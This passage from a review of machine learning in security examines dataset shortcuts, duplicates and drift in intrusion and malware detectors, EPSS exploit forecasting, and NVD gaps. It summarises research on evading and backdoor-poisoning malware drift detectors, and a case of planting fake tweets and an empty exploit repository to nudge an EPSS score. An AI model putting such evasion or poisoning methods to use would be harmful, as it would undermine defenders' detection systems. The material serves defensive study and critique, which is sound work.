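Flood and colleagues found that a single feature was enough for an F1 score of at least 0.96 on nine of the 12 attack types they could measure this way in CIC-IDS2017. The features often had little to do with the attack. For DoS Hulk in the 2018 dataset, one effective feature was the size of the first TCP window, which indicates how much data a machine is ready to receive. In the 2017 dataset, a forest that used only this feature failed to recognise any Hulk traffic.

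The measures are meant as warnings and can be wrong. Flood and colleagues tested them on CTU-13, a botnet dataset they hadn't used in designing the measures. The measure based on background ports had a false positive rate of about 20%, because some of the malware really did use the services on those ports. A class can also look mislabelled because it is hard to tell apart from normal traffic. But the measures flagged problems three times as often in the seven network datasets as in a collection of mostly real data from other fields, so the problems probably aren't just a feature of rare events.

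### Duplicates and imbalance

When a dataset contains duplicates, a model can score well on the test by memorizing records it saw in training. In a random 75–25 split, a test record with two identical copies elsewhere in the data has a 94% chance (1 − 0.25²) of having at least one in the training set. Port scans are especially repetitive because the attacker sends nearly the same packet to thousands of ports. Their records often become identical once researchers remove the port number. After Zaro deleted duplicates and records with contradictory labels, only 7,695 port-scan flows remained, compared with about 159,000 in Engelen and colleagues' version.

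Deleting exact copies leaves behind flows that are very similar, such as those from the same burst of an attack. To limit how often such flows appeared in both the training and test data, Zaro also trained detectors on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and tested them on the latest 30%. A convolutional network's detection rate fell from 99.9% to 96.2%, and a random forest's from 100% to 99.5%. Both drops were modest, but the later flows still came from the same tools on the same network.

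Some newer datasets have even more duplicates. *A Structural Analysis of Intrusion Detection System Datasets and Practical Implications*, by da Silva, de Souza Silva and colleagues, examines five that the Canadian institute has published since 2023. In CIC IoT 2023, which has 45 million records and is by far the most cited of the five, 53% of the records are duplicates. In another, exactly 50% are duplicates, which suggests that somebody stored or loaded every record twice. A third dataset is about half duplicates and has no usable labels, only a note that it needs labelling by hand. The most recent, from 2025, has no duplicates or missing values.

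These datasets are also very unbalanced, often with more attacks than harmless traffic, unlike real networks. Only 2.34% of the records in CIC IoT 2023 are harmless, so a useless detector that flagged every record as an attack would have an F1 score of 0.988.

Imbalance among attack types causes a different problem. CIC-IDS2017 has over 230,000 records of DoS Hulk but only 11 of Heartbleed, an attack that steals data from a server's memory. As with the poisoned malware classifiers, an overall score can hide a complete failure on a small group. Catillo and colleagues give an example of two detectors that both catch 99% of attacks, although one misses two of the three attack types entirely.

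A common remedy, called SMOTE, creates extra examples of a rare attack by choosing points between existing ones. This evens out the numbers but adds little variety. One feature has the same value in 72.7% of the Heartbleed flows, and Flood and colleagues found that this share fell only to 71.4% after they applied SMOTE.

### Trying a detector on another network

A shortcut that works in one laboratory often fails in another, so testing a detector on a second network can reveal problems that an ordinary test misses. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, did this with versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that share the same features. They trained XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, on one network and tested it on both. They then removed three groups of suspicious features in stages.

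| Features removed | F1, same network | F1, other network | Attacks missed on other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 0.997 | 0.05 | 96.6% |
| TTL and packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.03 | 98.5% |
| TTL, packet lengths, TCP flags and window sizes | 0.997 | 0.81 | 12.9% |

Two of these detectors missed nearly every attack elsewhere, which could not have been predicted from their scores on the same network. Removing more shortcuts didn't always help, since the second step made the results slightly worse. Atif and Ali think the misleading information was spread over many features.

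Even the third detector would be hard to use. Half the test flows were attacks, so its scores imply it flagged about 27% of harmless traffic, which would mean about 270,000 false alerts a day on the million-event network. The 0.81 is probably also too high, because Atif and Ali chose this set of features because it worked well on the second network. A language model they trained for the same task flagged 78% of the second network's harmless traffic.

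Other tests had similar results. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest had an accuracy of 95.08% on one dataset and 99.79% on another, but did much worse when trained on one and tested on the other. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), kept each network's own harmless traffic and added attacks from other networks. The detectors missed most of these attacks, but there were exceptions, such as a detector that recognised botnet traffic with an F1 score of 82% although its training data contained none.

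The two datasets that Atif and Ali used come from different networks and also contain almost entirely different attacks. Zaro found that detectors miss many attacks they weren't trained on, even when the network is the one they were trained on. To separate the effect of a new network from that of new attacks, researchers would have to run the same attacks on both networks.

Testing a model on more than one dataset doesn't always show whether it generalises. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (2026) presents accuracies of 98.7% on CIC-IDS2017 and 98.2% on an older dataset as evidence that its model does. But the model appears to have been trained on each dataset separately, in which case the results show only that it can do well on two laboratory tests.

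### Can synthetic data help?

*Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI* (Kanchi, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 papers from leading venues and found that 32 reported at least one data problem that had hurt their classifier. Twenty reported limited or biased training data, the most common problem, and 14 reported changes over time. The review counts only problems that researchers noticed and reported. Flood and colleagues looked at 38 papers that used the seven network datasets and found only a few whose authors seemed to have examined the raw traffic, so wrong labels and failed attacks probably often go unreported.

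Kanchi and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by training generative models on the existing data for seven security tasks and adding the artificial records to the training sets. Their own generator improved the classifier's performance by up to 32.6% at detecting attempts to divert internet traffic by announcing false routes, a task with only about 180 training examples. But most generators, including theirs, failed to help on three of the tasks, which had wrong labels, overlapping classes or mostly empty features. Five of the six existing generators couldn't produce usable data for at least one task.

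A generator trained on a flawed dataset is likely to copy its flaws. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on artificial records modelled on CIC-IDS2017 had an F1 score of 0.96 on the dataset's original records, compared with 0.97 for one trained on the original records. Artificial records like these are useful if privacy law prevents an organisation from sharing its data. But the test records came from the same laboratory as the records the generator imitated, so the detector would have scored just as well if the generator had reproduced every shortcut in them. Mixing artificial and original records without controlling the share of each class gave a lower score of 0.87.

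Running new attacks is more promising because it can add behaviour that the original dataset lacks. Flood and colleagues staged denial-of-service attacks with 60 combinations of connection speed and web page size, whereas CIC-IDS2017 has one. The average similarity of flows within a cluster fell from 0.98 to 0.89, and the share of nearly identical pairs in the most uniform cluster fell from 98% to 62%.

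*ConCap*, a tool described in a 2025 paper of that name, automatically generates and labels attack traffic that researchers can combine with harmless traffic from a large real network. The attacks have to look as if they came from that network. If they differ in time-to-live (TTL) values or other traces of where they were recorded, a detector can learn to tell the two sources apart without learning anything about attacks.

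## How detectors age as threats change

A detector learns from past examples, but attackers and ordinary users keep changing what they do. Concept drift is change over time in threats or normal activity that makes a trained model less accurate. It can make a detector unreliable even if nobody has attacked it and its training data were labelled correctly.

The most obvious reason detectors age is that new threats appear. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recent versions of GodFather, a piece of Android malware. Older banking malware put a fake login screen on top of the real app. The recent versions of GodFather instead run the real app inside an environment the attacker controls and intercept what the victim types. A detector trained to recognise fake screens might miss them.

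Normal activity changes too. *DRIFT* (Lee, Jung and Jeong, 2026) notes that about a third of the entries in a list of the million most popular web domains are replaced within a year. The new names are unfamiliar to an older detector and can set off false alarms.

A feature's meaning can also change. When few websites encrypted their connections, encryption was some evidence that a login page was genuine, but phishing pages now commonly use it too. The chance that an input with the same features is malicious has changed, even though the inputs may look much as they always did.

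Drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, as when an old malware family returns. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) consider abrupt drift the easiest to detect.

### Testing in time order

Many tests hide drift because researchers shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets, which mixes later files into the training data. Suppose a year-long collection includes a new malware family whose 1,000 files all appear in December. A random 80–20 split puts about 800 of those files in the training set and 200 in the test set, so the model recognises the family easily. In real use, a detector trained in November would have had no examples of the family when the first files appeared.

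*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) set out three rules for avoiding this and related mistakes in tests of malware detectors:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The harmless and malicious files in each test period must come from that same period. If the malware is from 2014 and the harmless apps are from 2019, a model can score well just by telling old apps from new ones.
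- The test set must contain a realistic share of malware, which for Android apps they took to be about 10%.

A test in time order produces a series of scores, one for each period. TESSERACT combines them into a single number called area under time (AUT), the average of successive pairs of scores. For scores *f*(1) to *f*(*N*),

AUT = [1 / (*N* − 1)] × the sum, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1, of [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2.

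If a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive periods, the adjacent pairs average 0.8 and 0.6, and the AUT is the average of those two numbers, 0.7. This equals the plain average of the three scores because they fall evenly. In general, the first and last periods count half as much as the others, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give an AUT of 0.75 but a plain average of 0.7.

AUT doesn't show whether a detector's performance is improving or declining. A detector that scored a steady 0.7 would have the same AUT as the one that fell from 0.9 to 0.5, but would be far more useful in the fourth period.

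### Twelve years of Android malware

Two large benchmarks, from overlapping teams, cover Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for lack of data. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) has about a million apps and records features such as the permissions each one requests and the web addresses it contains. McNdroid has 858,859 apps and adds records of what each app did in a sandbox and a "call graph" of which parts of its code use which others. Both benchmarks count an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did.

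The table shows F1 scores for LightGBM, the tree-based model used in EMBER. LAMDA's training data cover 2013 and 2014 except for the last month of each year, and those two months are the first test set. McNdroid's training data cover only 2013, and its first test uses apps from 2014.

| Benchmark and features | First test | 2016–17 | 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA, code and permissions | 0.975 | 0.595 | 0.472 |
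| McNdroid, code and permissions | 0.916 | 0.403 | 0.357 |
| McNdroid, the same plus call graph | 0.919 | 0.395 | 0.480 |

LAMDA's first test breaks TESSERACT's time rule because the model was trained partly on data from 2014 and tested on apps from the end of 2013. This probably made little difference, since scores in the two test months were nearly identical.

Nearly all of the decline in the detector's performance in LAMDA came from missed malware. The share of malware it missed rose from 1.7% in the first test to 50.5% in 2016–17 and 64.1% in 2018–25, while its false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. An organisation using such a detector would see fewer false alerts each year and could easily take that as a sign that the detector was working well.

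The F1 scores for the latest years exaggerate the decline. LAMDA was meant to have equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps, but it has only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025, compared with over 44,000 harmless ones in each year. At a false positive rate of 1.3%, the detector would raise about 580 false alarms on the 2025 apps. Even if it caught all 23 malicious ones, its F1 score for that year would be about 0.07. Malware shrank from 15% of the sample in 2023 to under 2% in 2024, which lowers the F1 score of any detector that raises false alarms, but Haque and colleagues treat the sharp fall between those years as drift. Leaving out 2025 would raise the average for the last period from 0.472 to roughly 0.53. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on the mix of apps, so the ageing is real, though the rate for 2025 is based on very few examples.

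Detectors' performance also doesn't decline steadily. In LAMDA, F1 scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered in 2019–22 and then fell again. In McNdroid, the model that also used the call graph did better in 2018–25 than in 2016–17. Kamol and colleagues conclude that drift doesn't simply grow with the number of years since training.

Their counts of malware families suggest why. The 2013 training year contains 6,839 apps from a family called Dowgin and two from one called Dnotua. By 2018 Dowgin had fallen to 17 apps and Dnotua had grown to 5,053, about 15% of that year's malware. In 2019 Dowgin was back up to 980 and Dnotua down to 451. A detector trained in 2013 would have performed poorly in 2017 and 2018, but the malware after that would have been more like its training data. Some of the returning apps may be old ones submitted late, since the benchmarks date apps by submission,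 not creation.

Kamol and colleagues also measured how much each year's apps differed from those of 2013, and found that harmless apps had changed more than malware. Yet in LAMDA, which draws on the same source of apps, false positives became rarer. A large change in the data doesn't necessarily make a detector worse, which makes ageing harder to detect from the data alone.

### Computer-generated domain names

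The balance of errors is different when detecting the domain names that malware uses. Malware on an infected machine often has to contact a server for instructions. If it always used the same domain name, defenders could block that name, so some malware runs a domain generation algorithm, which produces thousands of names to try. The attacker needs to register only a few of them. Detectors are designed to recognise the generated names by their spelling.

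Lee and colleagues gathered 149 million generated names and 49 million harmless ones from 2017 to 2025. They trained their own detector, DRIFT, and ten others on names from 2017–19 and tested them on names from each later year. The table gives percentages for DRIFT and two of the older detectors.

| Detector | Generated names missed, 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | Harmless names flagged, 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
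|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame (2016) | 5.0 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 12.0 |
| HMT (2023) | 6.9 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| DRIFT (2026) | 4.0 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 9.7 |

These detectors aged much more slowly than the Android ones, but their false positive rates roughly tripled. On a network that looked up a million harmless names a day, DRIFT's false alerts would have risen from about 33,000 to about 97,000. The harmless names it flagged included "hexieshaanxi", which is romanised Chinese, and "jgpnis", an acronym for the bus service of a Serbian city. Neither looks much like the English words that dominate the training data.

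Most of the rise in false positives came in 2024, and changes in how the researchers obtained the data may account for some of it. One of the two lists of harmless names closed in 2022, and the number of entries collected per year fell from 15.6 million in 2022 to 1.9 million in 2024. The archive of generated names also grew from 81 families to 148 in 2024. Some of the 67 added families may have existed before that year, so the increase in missed names may partly reflect better collection.

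DRIFT's training begins with exercises that don't require labels, such as filling in hidden characters and putting shuffled ones back in order. These are meant to teach the model how names are built before it learns which ones are malicious. This seems to help, since DRIFT missed fewer generated names than the other detectors in the comparison. But it still missed 14.4% of names from the 83 families absent from its training data.

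### Retraining and drift alarms

The simplest remedy is to retrain the detector on a schedule, which may also weaken attacks computed using an old copy of the model. Retraining has to continue for as long as the detector is in use. Lee and colleagues found that even models trained on names from 2023 started with low error rates but became noticeably worse within a year or two.

One study compared two ways of keeping a detector current. The first trained a new model each year on all the data so far, and the second briefly updated the existing model on the newest year's data alone. Both helped, and the brief updates generally gave better results the following year.

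McNdroid seems to show the opposite. A model trained on one year at a time averaged an F1 score of 0.509 across the whole period after its update on the 2024 apps, compared with 0.893 for a model retrained on all the data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, meaning that new training overwrites what the model learned before. Just over 1% of the 2024 apps were malicious, so the model learned very little about malware from that update. Mixing in some stored examples from earlier years raised the score to 0.763.

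The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues tested each model only on the next year, while the McNdroid average also includes old apps. Which result matters more depends on whether old threats return, and Dowgin's history suggests that they can.

Retraining takes computing time and fresh labels, so another approach is to retrain only when an alarm signals that the data have changed. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested three such alarms. Their new alarm uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the training files without needing labels. It then tracks the ratio of files outside the boundary to files inside. If 50 of one month's 1,000 files fall outside the boundary, the ratio is 50/950, or about 0.05. If 200 of the next month's 1,000 files fall outside, the ratio is 0.25, and the jump would trigger retraining.

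Four hundred experiments with four types of classifier and 20 combinations of malware families compared never retraining, retraining regularly and retraining after one of three alarms. Each alarm gave accuracy close to that of regular retraining, with far fewer retrainings, and the new alarm generally did best.

These alarms respond to any change in the files, whether or not it affects the detector's accuracy. The large changes in harmless Android apps might set one off while the detector's false positive rate was still low. An alarm may also stay silent when a feature's meaning changes, since the files can look the same. Measuring the detector's accuracy directly would avoid both problems, but that requires correct labels for new files, which the security team usually lacks.

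Disagreement between detectors is another warning sign that can be measured without labels. Kamol and colleagues trained a separate model on each of McNdroid's three kinds of feature. Agreement between the models fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below zero in 2024, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

### Choosing what experts label

An analyst can review about 80 files a day, according to *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026). Active learning is meant to make the most of that time by selecting the files whose labels would improve the model most, usually those it classifies with the least confidence.

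Kamol and colleagues tested this with monthly updates and different numbers of labels. They used two existing methods, one by Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) and the other CADE, the system for spotting unfamiliar inputs that Flood and colleagues tested on network traffic. The table shows F1 scores for models using code and permissions. The working-day figures assume 80 files a day.

| Labels a month | Analyst's working days | Chen's method, 2016–17 | Chen's method, 2018–25 | CADE, 2018–25 |
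|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.617 | 0.186 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.826 | 0.672 | 0.195 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 0.862 | 0.701 | 0.211 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.870 | 0.705 | 0.206 |

With 50 labels a month, which take less than a day's work, Chen's method had an F1 score of 0.617 in 2018–25. The best model that was not retrained on later apps scored 0.357 on the same features. Increasing the labels to 400 a month raised the score of Chen's method by only another 0.09. CADE scored lower than the model that was not retrained, even with 400 labels, so the method seems to matter more than the number of labels. However, the models also differ in design, so the choice of which apps to label may not explain the whole gap.

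Chen's method was designed for an initial training set in which every file has a label. Amalapuram and colleagues found that it does worse when many labels are missing, a weakness this table doesn't show. On a set of Windows files, its AUT fell from 0.795 with full labels to 0.613 with partial labels, and on Android apps it fell from 0.879 to 0.780. These AUTs are based on the area under the precision–recall curve instead of F1.

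Their alternative, SEED, scored 0.810 and 0.855 with partial labels. In the main experiments, only 20% of the initial training files had labels. SEED matches each unlabelled file with a similar labelled one and trains the model to treat the two alike. When a new month's unlabelled files arrive, it sends the ones least like past data to an analyst.

Labels for new files are also the least reliable, and methods that store past examples to prevent forgetting can make errors worse, because the model may train on a wrongly labelled file again at every update. SEED therefore waits for labels to settle before adding new files to the store. Amalapuram and colleagues tested this with 10% to 80% of labels wrong, and report that the delay limits how far errors spread and makes learning more stable. But it also means that examples of the newest threats take longer to enter the store.

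In LAMDA, Haque and colleagues found that 5.2% of the apps from 2017 they had labelled malicious later counted as harmless, compared with less than 0.1% for each year from 2019 to 2022. A fixed allowance for label errors would have been far too low for 2017 and too high for 2019 to 2022.

Some systems save analysts' time by letting the model label new files. Amalapuram and colleagues warn that this can cause "self-poisoning", in which a model trains on its own labeling mistakes.

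### Attacking the drift detector

Active learning gives attackers another target. If a security team reviews the strangest files by hand, an attacker has to get malware past the classifier without making it look strange. If the team then retrains on those files, an attacker can try to get poisoned files into the training data by making them unusual.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested evasion and poisoning attacks in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. Their simulated security team used a neural network to classify a month's files and a separate drift detector to pick the most unusual ones, 500 in most tests, for an analyst to review. Malware got through only if the classifier labelled it benign and the drift detector didn't select it. The attacker knew 10% of the training data and practised on surrogate models.

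The researchers tried two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE's model compresses each file into a short list of numbers, arranged so that files of the same class lie close together. It then measures the file's distance *d* from the centre of each class and compares it with *m*, the median distance for training files of that class:

drift score = |*d* − *m*| / (*b* · *m*), where *b* is a constant.

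A file is strange if its score is high for every class. Transcendent instead calculates the share of a class's training files that fit the class no better than the new file does. If that share is only 2%, the new file is a poor match. Transcendent can make this comparison using either a compressed representation like CADE's or the classifier's last internal layer.

| Attack | Classifier alone | Classifier and drift detector together |
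|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Larger changes generally worked better, with success reaching 100% on Windows files and 99% on Android apps | Against CADE, making large changes larger could reduce success; Transcendent was much easier to evade when it used the classifier's internal layer |
| Poisoning | Success reached 100% on Windows files and over 99.9% on Android apps | With CADE's kind of representation, adding more poisoned files could reduce success |

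Yang and colleagues don't report how often the attacks fooled a drift detector by itself, so we can't tell from the table which weaknesses are the detector's and which are the classifier's.

Evasion became harder because the attacker had to fool both the classifier and CADE. Large changes made the malware look harmless to the classifier, but they also gave it combinations of features unlike any in CADE's training data. On Android apps, raising the number of altered features from 50 to 100 slightly increased success against the classifier alone, but reduced success against the classifier and CADE together for two of the three surrogate models.

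Transcendent lost much of this advantage when it used the classifier's internal layer. Changes that moved malware towards the classifier's harmless class also made the malware look like an ordinary member of that class to the drift detector.

The poisoning attack was a backdoor like the one Severi and colleagues designed. The attacker planted it in correctly labelled harmless files that the security team used for retraining. Against the classifier alone, poisoning added little when the trigger was large, because adding the trigger's features to malware already fooled an unpoisoned model on Windows files every time. Poisoning made more difference with small triggers, raising the success rate from 78% to 86% on Windows files and from 72% to 88% on Android apps.

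Adding more poisoned files could backfire on an attacker targeting CADE, because CADE's model must reconstruct each file from its compressed version. The model had to spread out many similar poisoned files to tell them apart, and there was little room near the centre of the harmless class. Malware with the trigger therefore landed farther from that centre and looked more unusual.

This protection is a side effect of CADE's design, and CADE was also the method that adapted poorly to later Android apps. The experiments helped the attacker by poisoning every file added during retraining, but they also helped the defender by having an analyst review 500 of about 6,200 Windows files (8%), which would take more than six working days.

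A fixed review budget has a weakness that Yang and colleagues didn't test. An attacker could submit 500 harmless but very strange files in the same month as moderately strange malware, which would push the malware off the analyst's list. The team could make this harder by limiting how many files on the list come from one source, or by reviewing some files at random. Random review would also let the team estimate how much malware its detector now misses.

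## Forecasting threats from unreliable reports

When a classifier scores a file, the file is already either malicious or harmless, and an analyst with enough time could usually find out which. A forecast is about something that hasn't happened yet, such as whether attackers will exploit a newly published flaw next month. The answer comes later, and may never come, since many attacks go unnoticed. Forecasters also can't examine a future attack as they could a file, so they rely on what people have published about the flaw, such as descriptions, severity ratings, social media posts and sample attack code. A forecast can also change the outcome. If a high score leads organisations to patch a flaw, attackers have less reason to exploit it, and the forecast then looks like a false alarm.

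A single outcome can't show that a 10% forecast was wrong, so researchers check many forecasts together. If attackers exploited about 100 of every 1,000 flaws with a 10% score, the forecasts are calibrated. The check only works if somebody notices and records the exploitation.

### From public evidence to a probability

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a free daily forecast of exploitation for every flaw with a CVE number, the standard identifier for publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the scores. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which turned public evidence about each flaw into 1,477 features.

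| Evidence | Features | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the affected product | 1,096 | National Vulnerability Database |
| Type of weakness | 188 | National Vulnerability Database |
| Words in the description | 147 | CVE list |
| References to advisories, patches and so on | 17 | CVE list and National Vulnerability Database |
| Severity metrics | 15 | National Vulnerability Database |
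| Inclusion in attack-testing tools | 4 | Four scanning tools |
| Published attack code | 3 | Exploit-DB, GitHub and Metasploit |
| Inclusion in lists of notable flaws | 3 | US government, Google and Trend Micro |
| Number of tweets in the last 7, 30 and 90 days | 3 | Twitter |
| Age of the flaw | 1 | CVE list |

The model consisted of decision trees, much like EMBER's. Its training labels came from four organisations' sensor networks, which mostly use signatures to recognise attempts to exploit known flaws. An attempt counted even if it failed or targeted a machine that didn't have the flaw. An EPSS score is therefore the probability that the sensors will record at least one attempt, anywhere, in the next 30 days. It doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do or how likely it is to hit a particular organisation.

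Jacobs and colleagues trained EPSS on data up to the end of October 2022, scored all 192,035 published flaws as they stood on 1 December, and compared the scores with the next 30 days of sensor records. The sensors recorded exploitation attempts on almost 8,000 flaws, about 4% of the total. At a threshold of 0.36, EPSS flagged 3.5% of all flaws. It caught 67.8% of the exploited flaws, and 78.5% of those it flagged were exploited. At a threshold of 0.088, it flagged 7.3% of all flaws and caught about 82% of the exploited ones. To catch as many using CVSS, the standard severity rating from 0 to 10, an organisation would have had to patch every flaw rated 7 or higher, which made up 58.1% of the total. Most companies fix far fewer, typically about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month.

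The forecasts were also well calibrated. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if exploited, 0 if not), was 0.0162. Jacobs and colleagues call this very low, but low scores are easy to get when most flaws are never attacked. Giving every flaw the same 4% chance would have scored about 0.039, so the model's error was a little over 40% of that.

Version 5, the current one, came out in June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, an announcement by Empirical Security, which trains the model, reports that it covers more than 318,000 flaws and scored 0.633 on data from 4 May 2026, compared with 0.514 for version 4. A perfect model would score 1 and a random guess about 0.025. Version 3 scored 0.78 in an earlier test, but the lower scores since then don't show that the forecasts have become worse. If the measure is still the area under the precision-recall curve,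 a random guess scores the same as the base rate, which would have fallen from about 4% in the older test to about 2.5%, making a high score harder to achieve. The comparison between versions 4 and 5 is fairer because both were tested on the same data, although the company that built the model also ran the test.

### Attacks that no sensor records

If there are no false records, EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw within 30 days, multiplied by the chance that sensors will record an attempt if one occurs. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of trying to exploit a flaw in a web server, and the same chance for a flaw in a power station's control equipment. If the sensors have a 90% chance of recording an attempt on the web server but only a 5% chance for the control equipment, the correct scores are 18% and 1%. Both forecasts would pass a calibration test perfectly,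 because the test uses the same sensors.

Recorded exploitation probably falls far short of actual exploitation for some equipment. Sensors miss attacks that have no signature yet, and most of them sit where a network meets the internet, according to Jacobs and colleagues. They are less suited to detecting attacks on industrial machinery, medical devices or cars. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) compares scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network attacked in 2015 and reports very low EPSS scores for this kind of equipment. It attributes the low scores to criminals' difficulty in making money from such attacks. That may be right, but poor sensor coverage would produce the same scores, so a low score should give a power network's operator little reassurance.

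The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, offers a partial check on EPSS. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski and colleagues (2025) took all 1,226 flaws then on the list and looked up their monthly EPSS scores from before they were added. Only 19.9% had reached 0.5, and 22.4% had no earlier score. The researchers conclude that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor of exploitation.

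A threshold of 0.5 is too strict a test, though. If 1,000 flaws each have a 5% chance of exploitation every 30 days, and the months are independent, attackers will exploit about 46% of them within a year, even though a perfect forecast would never put any of them above 0.05. The share of listed flaws that had passed 0.088 would be more informative, since an organisation might use that threshold. Koscinski and colleagues also found that CVSS rated 12 of 13 exploited Microsoft flaws at 7 or more, while EPSS put nine of them below 0.1. But CVSS rated more than half of the 600 Microsoft flaws in their sample that high, so it would have caught many exploited flaws even if its ratings were unrelated to exploitation.

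CISA's list isn't a complete record either. In December 2022, the sensors behind EPSS recorded attempts to exploit about 53% of the flaws on the list, and those flaws made up only 5.9% of all flaws with recorded attempts. A forecast trained to predict one record can therefore score poorly against the other.

### Crime forecasts trained on police records

Police forecasts of where crime will happen have had a similar problem. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied a published forecasting algorithm from the company PredPol to police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. The recorded offences were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, mostly poor and non-white, but estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. The forecasts followed the police records and would have directed police towards Black residents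 at about twice the rate of white residents.

A crime forecast based on police records can be wrong and still match later records. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, and police send 60% of their patrols to the first. They record 60 offences there and 40 in the second. A model trained on these records predicts that 60% of next month's offences will be in the first district, so the police send 60% of their patrols there again, and the new records match the forecast exactly. If they sent every patrol to the district with the higher forecast, the new records would include no offences from the second district.

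The effect is weaker for crimes that victims report, such as burglary, because those can enter the records regardless of where police patrol. Software exploitation is closer to the drug offences, since victims often don't know about it. Security companies probably write signatures first for flaws with published attack code and a lot of publicity, and EPSS treats both as signs of future attacks. Some of EPSS's measured accuracy may therefore come from predicting which flaws the sensors can recognise. Forensic investigations of break-ins would be a better test, because investigators try to find out how the attacker got in even if no signature exists.

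### Gaps in the National Vulnerability Database

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST, adds details such as severity ratings and lists of affected products to new CVE records. NIST used to aim to do this for every flaw, but submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and it has had a large backlog since early 2024. In April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would add details only to flaws that meet its priority criteria, and that others would wait unless a user asked for the details and staff had time. It moved the entire backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely scoring the severity of flaws that the submitting organisation had already scored, so many flaws now have only the submitter's score.

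NIST added details to nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that more than 67,000 new flaws had appeared by 18 September 2026, with a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. If NIST kept up its 2025 pace and worked only on new flaws, it would cover about 44% of the forecast total. Some flaws also get a CVE number late, and EPSS can't score a flaw until it has one. In IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), Eylam Milner, co-founder of a company that assigns these numbers, says that some flaws receive one almost immediately and others only after weeks or months.

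Version 3 of EPSS took at least 1,299 of its 1,477 features from the NVD. Gaps in the NVD probably do less damage than this suggests, because most of those features had little effect on the score. The number of references, published attack code and certain phrases in the description were among the strongest signals, and these come from other sources. But missing details can still mislead the model. Version 3 had a feature to mark a missing weakness type but none for a missing vendor, so a flaw in a Microsoft product with no vendor recorded would look like a flaw in an obscure company's product.

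Version 5 was tested less than three weeks after NIST changed its policy. Nearly all the vulnerabilities in the test predated the change, so the result can't show how well the model handles records that NIST leaves incomplete.

Those responsible for these records have started planning improvements. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST asked the public for ideas on modernising the NVD for AI-assisted research. In September, CISA proposed ways to measure the quality of CVE records, such as how often they need correcting, but set no targets or deadlines, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meanwhile, AI tools are finding more flaws and also producing more plausible-looking reports that people have to check.

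### Planting signals to move a score

Version 3 of EPSS used data from Twitter and GitHub, where anyone can post, and made no attempt to filter out tweets by bots. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that attackers might plant misleading material there, but knew of no case where this had happened. They also expected the variety of sources to limit how much an attacker could achieve.

*Exploiting Trusted Systems* (Ikar, 2024) describes an attempt to manipulate a threat-prediction score. Ikar, a data scientist at the security company Morphisec, chose a 2017 flaw in IBM messaging software that had few mentions on Twitter and no attack code on GitHub. Ikar posted AI-written tweets about the flaw and created a GitHub repository labelled as an exploit that contained only an empty file. According to the blog post, the flaw's score rose from 0.1 to 0.14 after the attempt, moving it from the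 41st to the 51st percentile.

Those scores must be percentages. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2017-1235* and Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2017-1235* both list a later score of 0.006 for the same flaw, which puts it at about the 70th percentile, so a score of 0.1 would rank far above the 41st. The planted signals therefore seem to have raised the probability from 0.1% to 0.14%, or by four chances in 10,000. The flaw passed a tenth of all others only because so many have tiny scores. Its new score would have had to be 63 times as high to reach the 0.088 threshold, so an organisation that patched by that threshold would have ignored the flaw before and after the signals were planted.

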